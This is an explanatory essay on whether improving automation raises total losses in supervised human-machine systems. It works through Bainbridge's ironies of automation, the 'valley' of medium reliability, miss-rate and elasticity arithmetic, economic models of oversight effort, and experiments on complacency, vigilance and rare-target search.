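# Do human-machine systems become more fragile as automation improves?

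## What does it mean to say that better automation makes a system more fragile?

On a modern airliner, an autopilot flies most of the route while two pilots watch it, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Power grids, chemical plants and trading desks work similarly, as do cars that steer themselves on a motorway but need a driver in the seat. In each case a machine does the routine work, and a person, the *supervisor*, watches it and has to step in when it fails. Since about 1980, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have argued that as the machine improves, the supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, and so copes worse with the failures that remain. Some writers go further, arguing that over a certain range, improving the machine makes people less safe.

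In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) describes a China Airlines 747 that slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The power loss would normally have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to work out the cause. The plane rolled and fell 31,500 feet in a vertical dive before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

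The episode counts as an *automation failure*, which is any case that the machine handles wrongly or hands back, either because of a fault or because its designers didn't build it for that case. Here the autopilot was not broken. The crew resumed control, which is called a *takeover*. They lacked *situation awareness*, which is knowing what state the system is in, what that state means and what will happen next.

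The *failure rate*, p, is the share of cases in which the machine would fail if left alone. The *miss rate*, m, is the share of those failures that the human supervisor does not catch or cannot repair. Their product is the share of all cases that end badly, excluding those where the supervisor overrides a machine that was right. *Performance under failure* is how well the human and machine do in cases where the automation fails, and *combined performance* is how well they do over all cases. Better automation can raise combined performance while lowering performance under failure, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from conflating the two.

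### The operator keeps the leftovers

The classic statement of the argument is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station, which investigators attributed partly to operator error. Strauch (2017) recalls that after the accident, many managers, designers and regulators wanted to remove human operators from such systems altogether.

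Bainbridge begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer could not think how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice, these tasks are watching the machine and taking over in an emergency, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people bad at both.

Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. Experienced plant operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become inexperienced again. If the output swings after they take over, they must also work out whether the plant or their own clumsy correction is the cause. Emergencies also tend to demand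 unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than average when they probably have less.

Operators also get worse at diagnosing problems, because people retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and they come to understand a plant by handling it and seeing what happens. They also need time to form a picture of the plant's current state, which they don't have when they must take control from a machine in a hurry. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen minutes to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

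Bainbridge thought it nearly impossible for people to monitor automation reliably. Experiments suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects, as the 747's autopilot did two years after the paper came out.

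Firms install a computer because it decides faster than a person and uses more information, so even a fully attentive supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them. At most, the supervisor can judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's task "impossible".

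Later researchers gave these problems separate names. *Complacency* is checking a machine less because it has been reliable so far. *Automation bias* is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. *Deskilling* is losing an ability through disuse, or never acquiring it because the machine does the work. All of them may depend on the *degree of automation*, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out the action. This is different from reliability, since a prototype self-driving car may do nearly all of the driving but make many more mistakes than a thermostat, which does very little.

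In Bainbridge's account, the severity of the problem depends partly on how easily a system can be shut down. A plant that can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically, and the operator's loss of skill then matters less. An aircraft in flight has to be kept stable, which is harder. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

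All this concerns the supervisor's job, and we can infer little from it about the total number of accidents. Bainbridge does cite a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without. But the cause was almost the opposite of complacency, since operators kept making the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

Strauch found 1,800 scholarly works citing the paper by November 2016, and people now apply it to experts who oversee AI agents, as in *AI and the ironies of automation*. Part of Bainbridge's argument already had experimental support when she wrote the paper. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller.

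The psychologist James Reason restated the case in his book *Human Error* (1990), in passages that Ashwin Parameswaran later quoted at length on the blog Macroresilience. Reason added that people fall back on stored routines under the stress of an emergency, and that an operator's routines come from monitoring and occasionally adjusting a plant that is running normally. He also quotes Duncan's 1987 remark that the more reliable the plant, the fewer chances operators have to practise intervening, and the harder the remaining interventions are.

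Norman accepted much of this but disagreed about the cause. He argued that automation does harm when it has an "intermediate level of intelligence", enough to take over the work but not enough to handle every abnormality or keep the crew informed. If the captain of the 747 had handed control to a first officer instead of an autopilot, he suggested, the first officer would probably have mentioned quite early that the aircraft needed more and more correction. Norman thought the crew lacked feedback, and he supported this with an accident that did not involve automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod because the first officer did not realise that the captain, who rarely answered callouts anyway, had become incapacitated. In earlier simulator tests by United Airlines, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground".

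If Norman is right, the difficulty is a design fault, and a machine that reported when it was having trouble could be both highly reliable and easy to supervise. Bainbridge's points about lost practice would still apply, because an autopilot that reported its problems would still do the flying.

### The valley

Norman proposed making automation either less intelligent or more intelligent, which implies that an intermediate level is the worst. The image of a valley came from robotics. In *The Uncanny Valley*, a 1970 essay published in an authorised English translation in 2012, Mori suggested that people's response to a humanlike robot shifts abruptly from empathy to revulsion when the robot looks almost, but not quite, lifelike.

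Parameswaran applied the idea to automation in his 2011 essay "People Make Poor Monitors for Computers". The essay draws on Bainbridge and Reason to discuss the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, then extends the argument to traders who rely on pricing models too complex for them to understand. It also quotes the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, who said that as reliability approaches but does not reach 100 percent, errors become harder to detect and recover from. A second essay, published on Macroresilience in 2012, describes an "uncanny valley" on the path to full automation, with a favorable level just before it.

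That essay describes a cycle. More data and better algorithms make a system more complex and give its operators poorer feedback. When something goes wrong, the usual response is an even better algorithm, or more slack and back-up systems, which delays the next catastrophe without removing its cause. Parameswaran's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) explains that going back to the older tools is hard because operators have lost their skill with them, and harder once a generation that never used them has taken over. His 2012 essay is mainly about the whole economy, which fits the idea of a human-machine system much less closely than a cockpit does.

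The best-known version of the valley is also the shortest. Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* is an undated entry on a website of explanatory articles, filed under Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017), a page about imagining how designs for AI could go wrong. It compares three robotic cars:

- A car that makes the correct decision 99% of the time forces its driver to grab the wheel every day. The driver stays alert, and the skill of overriding the car stays sharp.
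- A car that is right 99.99% of the time needs rescuing on one day in a hundred. Monitoring it feels unrewarding and the car seems safe, so the driver relaxes and gets rusty. After a couple of months the car crashes.
- A car that is right 100% of the time also lets its driver relax, and no harm comes of it.

The entry concludes that a 99.99% reliable system *can* be worse than a 99% reliable one, though safety improves again once reliability is high enough. The figures are consistent with each other if the car makes about a hundred decisions a day. But they don't include how often either driver fails to catch the car's errors, and the comparison depends on this. The 99% car needs rescuing a hundred times as often, so its driver has to succeed nearly every time for that car to be the safer one.

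John Cook's blog post *The valley of medium reliability* (2018) describes the same curve with other examples. Early satellite navigation was poor, so people treated its directions as suggestions. Cook thinks it became dangerous when it improved enough for people to trust it when they shouldn't have. It has since improved further and is less dangerous. Likewise, people on flood plains buy flood insurance and people on mountaintops don't need it, but people often go without it in places that could flood but haven't yet. These examples are plausible, but Cook gives no accident counts.

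Writers on this question describe different curves. Arbital and Cook put reliability on the horizontal axis, Parameswaran puts something closer to the degree of automation, and Norman puts "intelligence", a mixture of how much the machine can do and how well it communicates. Some put the supervisor's competence on the vertical axis, and others put the safety of the whole system. The version about reliability and total loss can be tested most directly, so *the valley* will mean a range of automation reliability in which total loss is higher than it was when the automation was less reliable. A decline in the supervisor's competence counts as a valley only if total loss also rises.

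### Three claims

"Better automation makes the system more fragile" can mean at least three things, none of which implies the others: that people perform worse when the machine fails, that total losses rise, or that the worst losses grow.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine fails in 100 of every 1,000 cases and its supervisor misses a tenth of the failures. The result is 10 accidents, each causing one unit of loss. An improved machine fails in only 10 of every 1,000 cases, but the supervisor, now bored and out of practice, misses half of them. A study of emergencies alone would show a fivefold rise in the miss rate, yet accidents have fallen from 10 to 5. Suppose four of these still cause one unit of loss each, but the fifth is noticed late and causes four. Total loss has still fallen, from 10 units to 8, so there is no valley, even though the supervisor handles failures worse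 and the worst accident is four times as bad as before.

The writers discussed so far commit themselves to different combinations:

| | People handle failures worse | Total losses rise | The worst losses grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | Yes | No such claim | No such claim |
| Norman, 1989 | Yes | No: accident rates fell | No such claim |
| Norman, 2014 | Yes | No: expects fewer accidents | Yes |
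| Macroresilience, 2012 | Yes | Yes, eventually | Yes |
| Arbital | Yes | Yes, over some range | No such claim |

Norman's 1989 paper is the clearest example of holding the first claim without the second. It describes crews whom automation had isolated from their aircraft, but the same passage reports that accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and that people usually credited the new technology. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a talk on self-driving cars, Norman (2014) expected automation to reduce accidents and injuries, but he thought that an accident, when it came, was "apt to be a big one", with many vehicles and a relatively high injury rate. He had no crash data to support this forecast. Parameswaran concedes that until now human performance has mostly suffered while the system as a whole has become vastly better. He would find the problem less acute if that were all, but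 he predicts that typical performance and the worst outcomes will both deteriorate.

The worst losses may grow partly because of safeguards. Reason observed that many hazardous technologies can now largely withstand single failures, but that the layers of defence that protect them also make the system opaque to the people who control it. Faults can then accumulate unseen. Parameswaran's example, again from Macroresilience, is a Malaysia Airlines flight of August 2005. A unit that measured the aircraft's acceleration could work with one of its six sensors dead, and the airline did not have to replace it. When another sensor failed, a software error that had gone unnoticed for a decade let the unit use the dead sensor's readings again, and false data reached the flight controls.

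Another route to fragility is *correlated failure*, in which one cause makes many units fail together. This might happen to a fleet of cars if they all ran the same faulty software. How much this matters depends on whether there is a *bounded worst case*, a limit on how much harm one failure can do. A single car crash has such a limit, but it is less clear that a failure spreading through a financial market does.

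The claim about total losses remains the contested one, and examples of spectacular failure cannot settle it. Armstrong, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) called the difficulty *The autopilot problem*, the title of their chapter in an Oxford report on the systemic risk of modelling. In an online discussion of that problem, a reader objected that only one of the usual examples, about cruise control, compared supervised automation with people working alone. The rest showed a human and a machine failing together, and the reader argued that humans without machines fail just as badly. The reader asked for evidence that the total success rate falls as the automation's success rate rises. Somebody suggested the financial crisis, but that example also lacks a comparison. Answering the question properly requires counting both the failures that supervisors caught and the ones they missed, at more than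 one level of reliability.

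## How much worse must the supervisor become before the whole system loses?

Let F = p × m be the share of cases that end in an uncaught failure. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, use the same product to ask how a company could justify testing self-driving cars on public roads with a human supervisor on board. They warn that m changes along with p: as the car gets better, the supervisor finds it harder to keep it safe. So everything depends on which of the two changes faster. (The derivations and worked numbers below are original, except those that come with a source.)

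Suppose an upgrade cuts the failure rate to a tenth of what it was. F falls as long as the miss rate rises less than tenfold. Beyond that, F rises and the system has entered a valley.

For small changes, the same rule uses an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. Treating m as a function of p, the slope of F is

dF/dp = m + p(dm/dp) = m(1 + ε), where ε = (p/m)(dm/dp).

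Here ε is the elasticity of the miss rate m with respect to the failure rate p. Complacency and deskilling make ε negative, because they raise m as p falls. A valley, where loss grows as the machine improves, occurs only where ε is below −1, meaning that a 1% fall in the failure rate brings more than a 1% rise in the miss rate.

The supervisor's miss rate also can't exceed 100%. A supervisor who already misses 10% of failures can get at most ten times worse, so if the machine now fails less than a tenth as often, the pair must be doing better, even if the supervisor now misses every failure. Likewise, a hundredfold fall in p can raise F only if the supervisor used to miss fewer than 1 failure in 100. So a valley across a large improvement requires a supervisor who was excellent to begin with.

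### The robotic car, with numbers

We can complete Arbital's comparison of the two cars by inventing rates at which their drivers miss failures. At 100 decisions a day, the 99% car fails once a day. If its alert driver misses 0.5% of these failures, it crashes 0.005 times a day, or once every 200 days. The 99.99% car fails once every 100 days, but if its driver misses 90% of the failures, it crashes 0.009 times a day. Failures are 100 times rarer, but the miss rate is 180 times higher, so the more reliable car crashes nearly twice as often. At these rates, it has a 50% chance of crashing within 77 days, which roughly matches Arbital's guess of a couple of months.

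Small changes to these assumptions make a big difference:

| Car's reliability | Failures per day | Share the driver misses | Crashes per day | Average days between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 200 |
| 99% | 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 50 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 90% | 0.009 | 111 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 99.995% | 0.005 | 100% | 0.005 | 200 |

If the alert driver misses 2% of failures instead of 0.5%, the valley disappears, because the 99.99% car is safer even if its driver never looks up. Arbital is right that the more reliable car *can* be worse, but in this example that depends on whether an alert driver fails once in 200 emergencies or once in 50, and I doubt many drivers know which describes them.

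The last row of the table shows where the valley must end. Once p falls to the old value of p × m, the car is as safe without supervision as the old car was with its alert driver. Here that value is 1% × 0.5% = 0.005%, or a reliability of 99.995%, so halving the 99.99% car's failure rate would be enough to reach it. A better original supervisor lowers this threshold, so the valley can extend further.

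### Why a sensible person might stop checking

Besides boredom and lost skill, m can rise because checking takes effort and finds an error less often when the machine is usually right. Several economic models start from this assumption.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) consider a worker who chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking an AI's answer. The worker catches an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is wrong with probability p(1 − q(e)), which is p × m again. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, keeping effort above any fixed level costs at least a constant divided by p. If the AI errs a tenth as often, this minimum is ten times higher. More sophisticated pay rules based only on accuracy have the same problem, although the minimum proved for them rises more slowly.

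Their result extends earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton. According to the school's summary of that work, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm facing these costs might reasonably delay adopting the AI, leave it unsupervised and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

These results concern the price of vigilance. To find out what happens to losses, hold the pay fixed instead. Yin and colleagues illustrate one of their results with a simple case in which the chance of catching an error equals the effort, and effort costs e²/2. If the worker earns R for each correct answer, the best choice is e = Rp, up to a maximum of 1. The miss rate is then 1 − Rp, and

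F = p(1 − Rp).

The share of wrong answers is largest when the machine's failure rate p is 1/(2R), where the worker misses half of the errors. With R = 50, a worker facing a 2% failure rate catches every error. Improving the failure rate to 1% raises the share of wrong answers from zero to 0.5%. Further improvement lowers the share, to 0.095% at a failure rate of 0.1%, even though the worker then misses 95% of the errors.

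Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, derive the same curve from a different setup. A person and an AI both look for a worthwhile project, and the organisation loses out if neither finds one. When their goals coincide and the AI's choice takes precedence, the chance of this is again p × m. The paper gives a condition under which a better AI always helps the organisation. In terms of p and m, the condition is that ε never falls below −1. In the paper's simplest example the loss is p(1 − p), so improving the AI does harm only while it is less than 50% reliable. That threshold assumes the person's reward is 1, and it rises to 99% if the reward is 50.

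In their model, however, the AI either finds the answer or returns nothing, so the person never has to notice a wrong answer. A supervisor who must also detect the failure has a harder job.

Dell'Acqua's model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* lets effort vary from case to case. A recruiter sees the AI's assessment of a candidate and can either follow it or spend effort to find the right answer. The recruiter follows assessments that seem confident and checks the uncertain ones. As the AI improves, combined accuracy follows a U-shaped curve. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter checks everybody, and perfect again when the AI is perfect. In between, the recruiter sometimes follows confident advice that is wrong. Dell'Acqua points out that the curve would be J-shaped if checking didn't guarantee the right answer. The accompanying experiment compared AIs that were right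 about 75% and 85% of the time, far below Arbital's 99.99%.

All three calculations assume a supervisor who makes no mistakes when the machine is bad enough. That assumption makes a valley more likely, because a perfect supervisor has the most room to get worse. Real people make mistakes even when they try, so the models probably overestimate how easily a better machine makes the whole system worse.

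The person in these models is acting reasonably. Suppose a driver bears all the harm from any crash and knows how reliable the car is. After an upgrade, this driver could keep watching as carefully as before and have fewer crashes. A driver who relaxes instead must consider the saved effort worth the extra risk. Crashes might increase, but the driver is no worse off. The valley is a problem when someone else bears the harm, such as a pedestrian or an employer, or when the driver misjudges the risk.

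In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens describes a failure that happens 0.1% of the time across all users but that a typical user never meets. Such a user may well trust the machine too much, but making the failure even rarer doesn't change their experience, so complacency has less room to grow. Unless lost skill offsets this, ε moves back towards zero and further improvements reduce losses again.

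### When the easy failures go first

The miss rate can also rise without any change in the supervisor. Suppose a machine fails 100 times, in 90 easy cases and 10 hard ones. The supervisor misses 1% of the easy failures and half of the hard ones, for a total of 5.9 misses. Engineers then fix all the easy cases. The number of missed failures falls from 5.9 to 5, but the miss rate rises from 5.9% to 50%, which an observer could mistake for a sharp decline in the supervisor's performance.

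If engineers only remove failures, and the supervisor stays equally good at catching each remaining kind, F cannot rise. But F can rise if the new version also fails in new ways. For example, if the new version has no easy failures but 20 hard ones, the machine fails a fifth as often, yet the supervisor misses 10 failures instead of 5.9.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulation with no human in it. They trained a neural network to drive a car, saved copies at successive stages, and tested each copy on the same scenarios. They then replayed the trips with a separate safety monitor, which used laser sensors to detect obstacles and could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. As the driving network improved, the monitor could become less effective, because a growing share of the remaining hazards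 were of kinds it couldn't handle. More training could even make the network safer by itself but the vehicle as a whole less safe. Neither complacency nor deskilling was responsible, because the monitor was a machine. The simulated car was primitive and only partly trained, so the study shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that each new version of the driving software needs testing together with the monitor. Each version may fail in different ways, so the monitor's miss rate can't be measured once and then multiplied by each new version's failure rate.

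The same mistake is possible with people. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) measures the safety of a human-AI pair by the chance that both miss the same hazard, and argues that even a fairly inaccurate AI can help a lot if their errors are weakly correlated. With fixed, independent error rates there is no valley, because F falls in proportion to p. Suppose an AI misses 1% of hazards and a person misses 5%. If their errors are independent, they both miss the same 0.05% of hazards. If the hazards the AI misses are also hard for people, and the person misses half of them, that share rises to 0.5%, ten times as many. The m in p × m therefore has to be the person's miss rate on the hazards the machine misses, and the person's average accuracy is a poor guide to that rate.

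### How much harm, and how often

So far every missed failure has counted equally, and the number of cases has stayed the same. Let c be the average harm per missed failure and N the number of cases the system handles. Then

loss = N × p × m × c.

Harm per failure may rise because the remaining cases are the hard ones. In Bainbridge's account, operators must handle whatever the designer could not automate. A car that copes with faded lane markings may still fail in a pile-up in fog. Harm per failure may also rise because other people come to depend on the system. A hospital that has stopped keeping paper records loses more from an hour's computer failure than one that still keeps them, even if the computer fails in the same way.

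The amount of use may rise because better machines attract more users. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper about controlling AI output in fields where mistakes do serious harm, gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. AI tools triple the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. More applications can also raise the miss rate, because even well-motivated reviewers can check only a limited number.

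A rise in loss needs more careful interpretation when it comes from N than when it comes from m. The agency may also be approving many more good applications. And if people use an automated car for trips they used to drive themselves, the comparison should include the crashes they would have had while driving.

The factors can combine to produce a valley even if none of them looks alarming alone. Suppose the failure rate p falls tenfold, while the miss rate m triples and both harm c and use N double. The increases multiply total loss by 12 and the lower failure rate divides it by 10, so total loss rises by 20%. More generally, loss rises as p falls when the elasticities of m, c and N with respect to p add up to less than −1.

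If use and harm both have limits, the valley must end. Since m is at most 1, loss can never exceed N × p × c. Let N_max and c_max be the highest values that N and c can reach. Then

loss ≤ N_max × c_max × p,

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as p does. Whatever the loss was originally, call it L₀, it must be lower than that once p is below L₀ / (N_max × c_max), and it stays lower for any smaller p. This is true however badly the supervisor has declined.

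The valley may still extend to very high reliability. For the car whose alert driver missed 0.5% of failures, it has to end by 99.995% reliability if crashes get no worse. If crashes could become ten times as harmful, it is only guaranteed to end by 99.9995%. A machine that stops improving at 99.99% can stay in the valley indefinitely.

Without limits on N and c, the arithmetic alone does not guarantee that the valley ends, though it might end for other reasons. If N × c rose twentyfold with every tenfold fall in p, losses would keep growing even if the supervisor never got any worse. Failures that can spread from one unit to many are the most worrying here.

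### When is the supervisor worth having?

Supervisors sometimes step in when the machine was right. Let v be the share of correctly handled cases that the supervisor spoils in this way. With a supervisor, the share of cases that end badly is pm + (1 − p)v, and without one it is p. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the supervisor helps only while

p(1 − m) > (1 − p)v.

The left side is the number of failures the supervisor repairs, and the right side is the number of correct decisions the supervisor ruins. The alert driver of the 99% car can ruin about 1% of the car's correct decisions, or one a day, before the car would do better alone. The relaxed driver of the 99.99% car, who catches a tenth of its failures, can ruin only one in 100,000, which is one wrong grab at the wheel every 1,000 days.

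The two mistakes rarely do equal harm. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out a more general way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the harms and benefits of their decisions, and the chance of a failure. If a missed failure means a collision and a wrong intervention means only some needless braking, the supervisor remains worth having for longer. But Terrosi and colleagues note that a car that brakes hard may get hit from behind, and that a more skilful controller could cause this by making bold but safe manoeuvres that set off the monitor.

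Wrong overrides also weaken the guarantee that a valley ends. As p approaches zero, losses from missed failures disappear, but losses from wrong overrides remain. Total losses reach zero only if v also falls or someone eventually removes the supervisor's ability to override.

If a person working alone gets a share h of cases wrong, supervised automation is an improvement only when pm + (1 − p)v is below h, again assuming equal harm. This is a separate question from whether there is a valley, because a system can get worse with an upgrade and still do better than a person working alone, or improve with every upgrade and still do worse.

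Arbital's cars illustrate the gap. RAND, a research organisation, puts the 2013 rate for American driving at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or one per 1.3 million miles. Suppose the 99% car travels 40 miles a day and crashes every 200 days, or every 8,000 miles. Even if only one crash in ten injured anybody, it would cause injuries at about sixteen times the 2013 rate. The 99.99% car would be worse still, so an ordinary car would be safer than either.

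But the average driver may be too low a standard. Goodall (2021) points out that national crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that only matches the average is "somewhere between drunk and sober". An attentive, sober driver who switches to such a car would take on extra risk.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) compares a person working alone, a person with AI advice and an AI working alone. The people in its model make mistakes because they treat the AI's advice as independent of what they already know, not because they get lazy or lose their skills. A doctor might see a worrying test result and then become more worried when an AI recommends treatment, without realising that the recommendation is based on the same test.

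The effect of improving the AI depends on how much of its information the person already has. If there is little overlap, even weak AI advice helps. With moderate overlap, weak advice makes people's decisions worse than if they had worked alone, and stronger advice makes them better. With a lot of overlap, a person with AI advice never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The low point therefore comes while the AI is still weak, whereas Arbital's comes when the AI is nearly perfect. But in all three cases, if people don't learn to use the advice better, a sufficiently strong AI does best deciding alone.

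## Do people miss more failures when failures are rare?

A better machine gives its supervisor fewer failures to catch, so total losses rise only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks (ε < −1). Psychologists have measured miss rates in similar situations since the 1940s, but they have studied several different effects, and results for one are easily miscited as evidence for another. The *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection during a watch. The *low-prevalence effect* is a tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Both can appear when no machine is helping, whereas complacency is a response to a reliable machine.

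### Attention over a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move in regular steps round a blank clock face and had to report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display comes from this line of research.

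Psychologists disagree about the cause. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that watchers become mindless and withdraw their effort. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003) by measuring how much mental workload and stress people felt. They concluded that watching takes effort that people can't keep up.

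Either way, this decline depends on time spent watching, and only indirectly on how reliable the machine is. Suppose a supervisor misses 10% of failures in the first half hour and 20% after that, with both the old machine and the new one. Then the upgrade doesn't change the miss rate, and total misses fall in proportion to failures. Fading attention can contribute to a valley if the upgrade changes the job, for instance if a supervisor who used to do half of the work by hand now only watches.

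### Complacency towards a reliable machine

In the best-known experiment on complacency, described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. A gauge went wrong sixteen times every ten minutes. The computer usually detected and corrected the fault, but when it didn't, the participant had to notice and press a key.

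For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of this group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, the number it caught alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The two groups did about equally well at first, but by the end of four half-hour sessions the variable-reliability group was catching more than 80% of the failures, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the gauge automation. The constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up.

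Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. Again, people were much worse at detecting failures after about 20 minutes if the computer's reliability stayed constant. But when they had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently and the computer's reliability made no difference. So complacency in the simulator seems to be mostly about where people look when other tasks compete for their attention. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Mackworth's volunteers, by contrast, had only one thing to watch, and their performance still declined.

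These results are limited evidence about reliability. If the subgroups were equal in size, both groups faced the same average number of failures and differed in whether the computer's performance varied. The direct test of reliability is within the constant group, comparing people whose computer missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes with people whose computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between them, which they called somewhat surprising. If people missed about the same share of the computer's failures in both cases, ε was near zero, and the better computer left about two-sevenths as many malfunctions undetected.

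The subgroups were small, probably six people each, so a moderate rise in the miss rate could have gone unnoticed. But a valley would require the miss rate to rise more than 3.5-fold, which is possible only if people with the worse computer missed fewer than 29% of its failures. That seems unlikely, because this group's detection was poor throughout.

A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They detected failures about equally well on all three, although the best display failed only a sixth as often as the worst. They did worse under a heavy workload, and they overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention almost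 equally between the displays, which suggests that they formed a single level of trust in the whole system. If so, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the whole system becomes more reliable.

Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) tested whether people would notice the only failure in a session, and how this varied with time spent watching and task complexity. A single failure is closer to a real emergency than repeated failures are, but the study didn't compare different failure rates.

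*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) compared levels of reliability in two studies. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and became worse at detecting its failures. They also detected failures less well as they gained experience with the system and when the monitoring task was more demanding. Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), apparently covers the same studies and adds that the people who reported the most trust in automation were generally the worst monitors.

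This is good evidence that people handle failures worse when the machine is more reliable, but it conflicts with the two experiments that found no such effect. They may have found none because 87.5% or even 95% reliability isn't high enough to make people complacent. But a higher miss rate alone doesn't show that there is a valley.

### Rare targets

We can apply the elasticity condition to results from research on visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find targets in images somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after correctly answering "nothing here" many times.

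In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the test with 20 people, who looked for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The last column below is the number of targets in 1,000 searches multiplied by the share people missed.

| Experiment | Searches with a target | Targets missed | Missed targets per 1,000 searches |
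|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| | 10% | 19% | 19 |
| | 2% | 31% | 6 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50% | 4% | 20 |
| | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| | 2% | 10% | 2 |

In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold when targets became fifty times rarer, so total misses fell by a factor of nearly twelve. For a change this large, we can estimate ε from the ratio of the logarithms as −ln(30/7)/ln(50), or about −0.37. The same calculation gives −0.35 for Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected searches, and both estimates are far from −1.

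In Wolfe's experiment, though, total misses would have fallen even if people had missed every rare target, because targets became 50 times rarer and a miss rate of 7% can rise at most 14-fold. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment is a fairer test because its steps were smaller. Going from 50% to 10% prevalence made targets five times rarer. Without corrections, the miss rate could have risen tenfold, but it rose 1.9-fold.

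People who could correct their answers missed 27% of the rarest targets before using the correction key and 10% afterwards. Fleck and Mitroff infer that searchers often saw the target but had already given the habitual answer. Rarity had no statistically significant effect on the corrected miss rates, but with only ten people in the group, the test could easily have failed to detect a real difference between 4% and 10%. Correction helps only if the job leaves time for it. A loan officer who realises the mistake two seconds later can still stop the loan, but a driver may already have hit something. In later work that Fleck and Mitroff discuss, Wolfe and colleagues found that penalising people for answering too fast slowed them down but left miss rates relatively high.

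*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated two reasons why people might miss more targets: they could be worse at telling targets from everything else (lower *sensitivity*), or they could want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter *criterion*). When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence (a standardised difference of 1.8), but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

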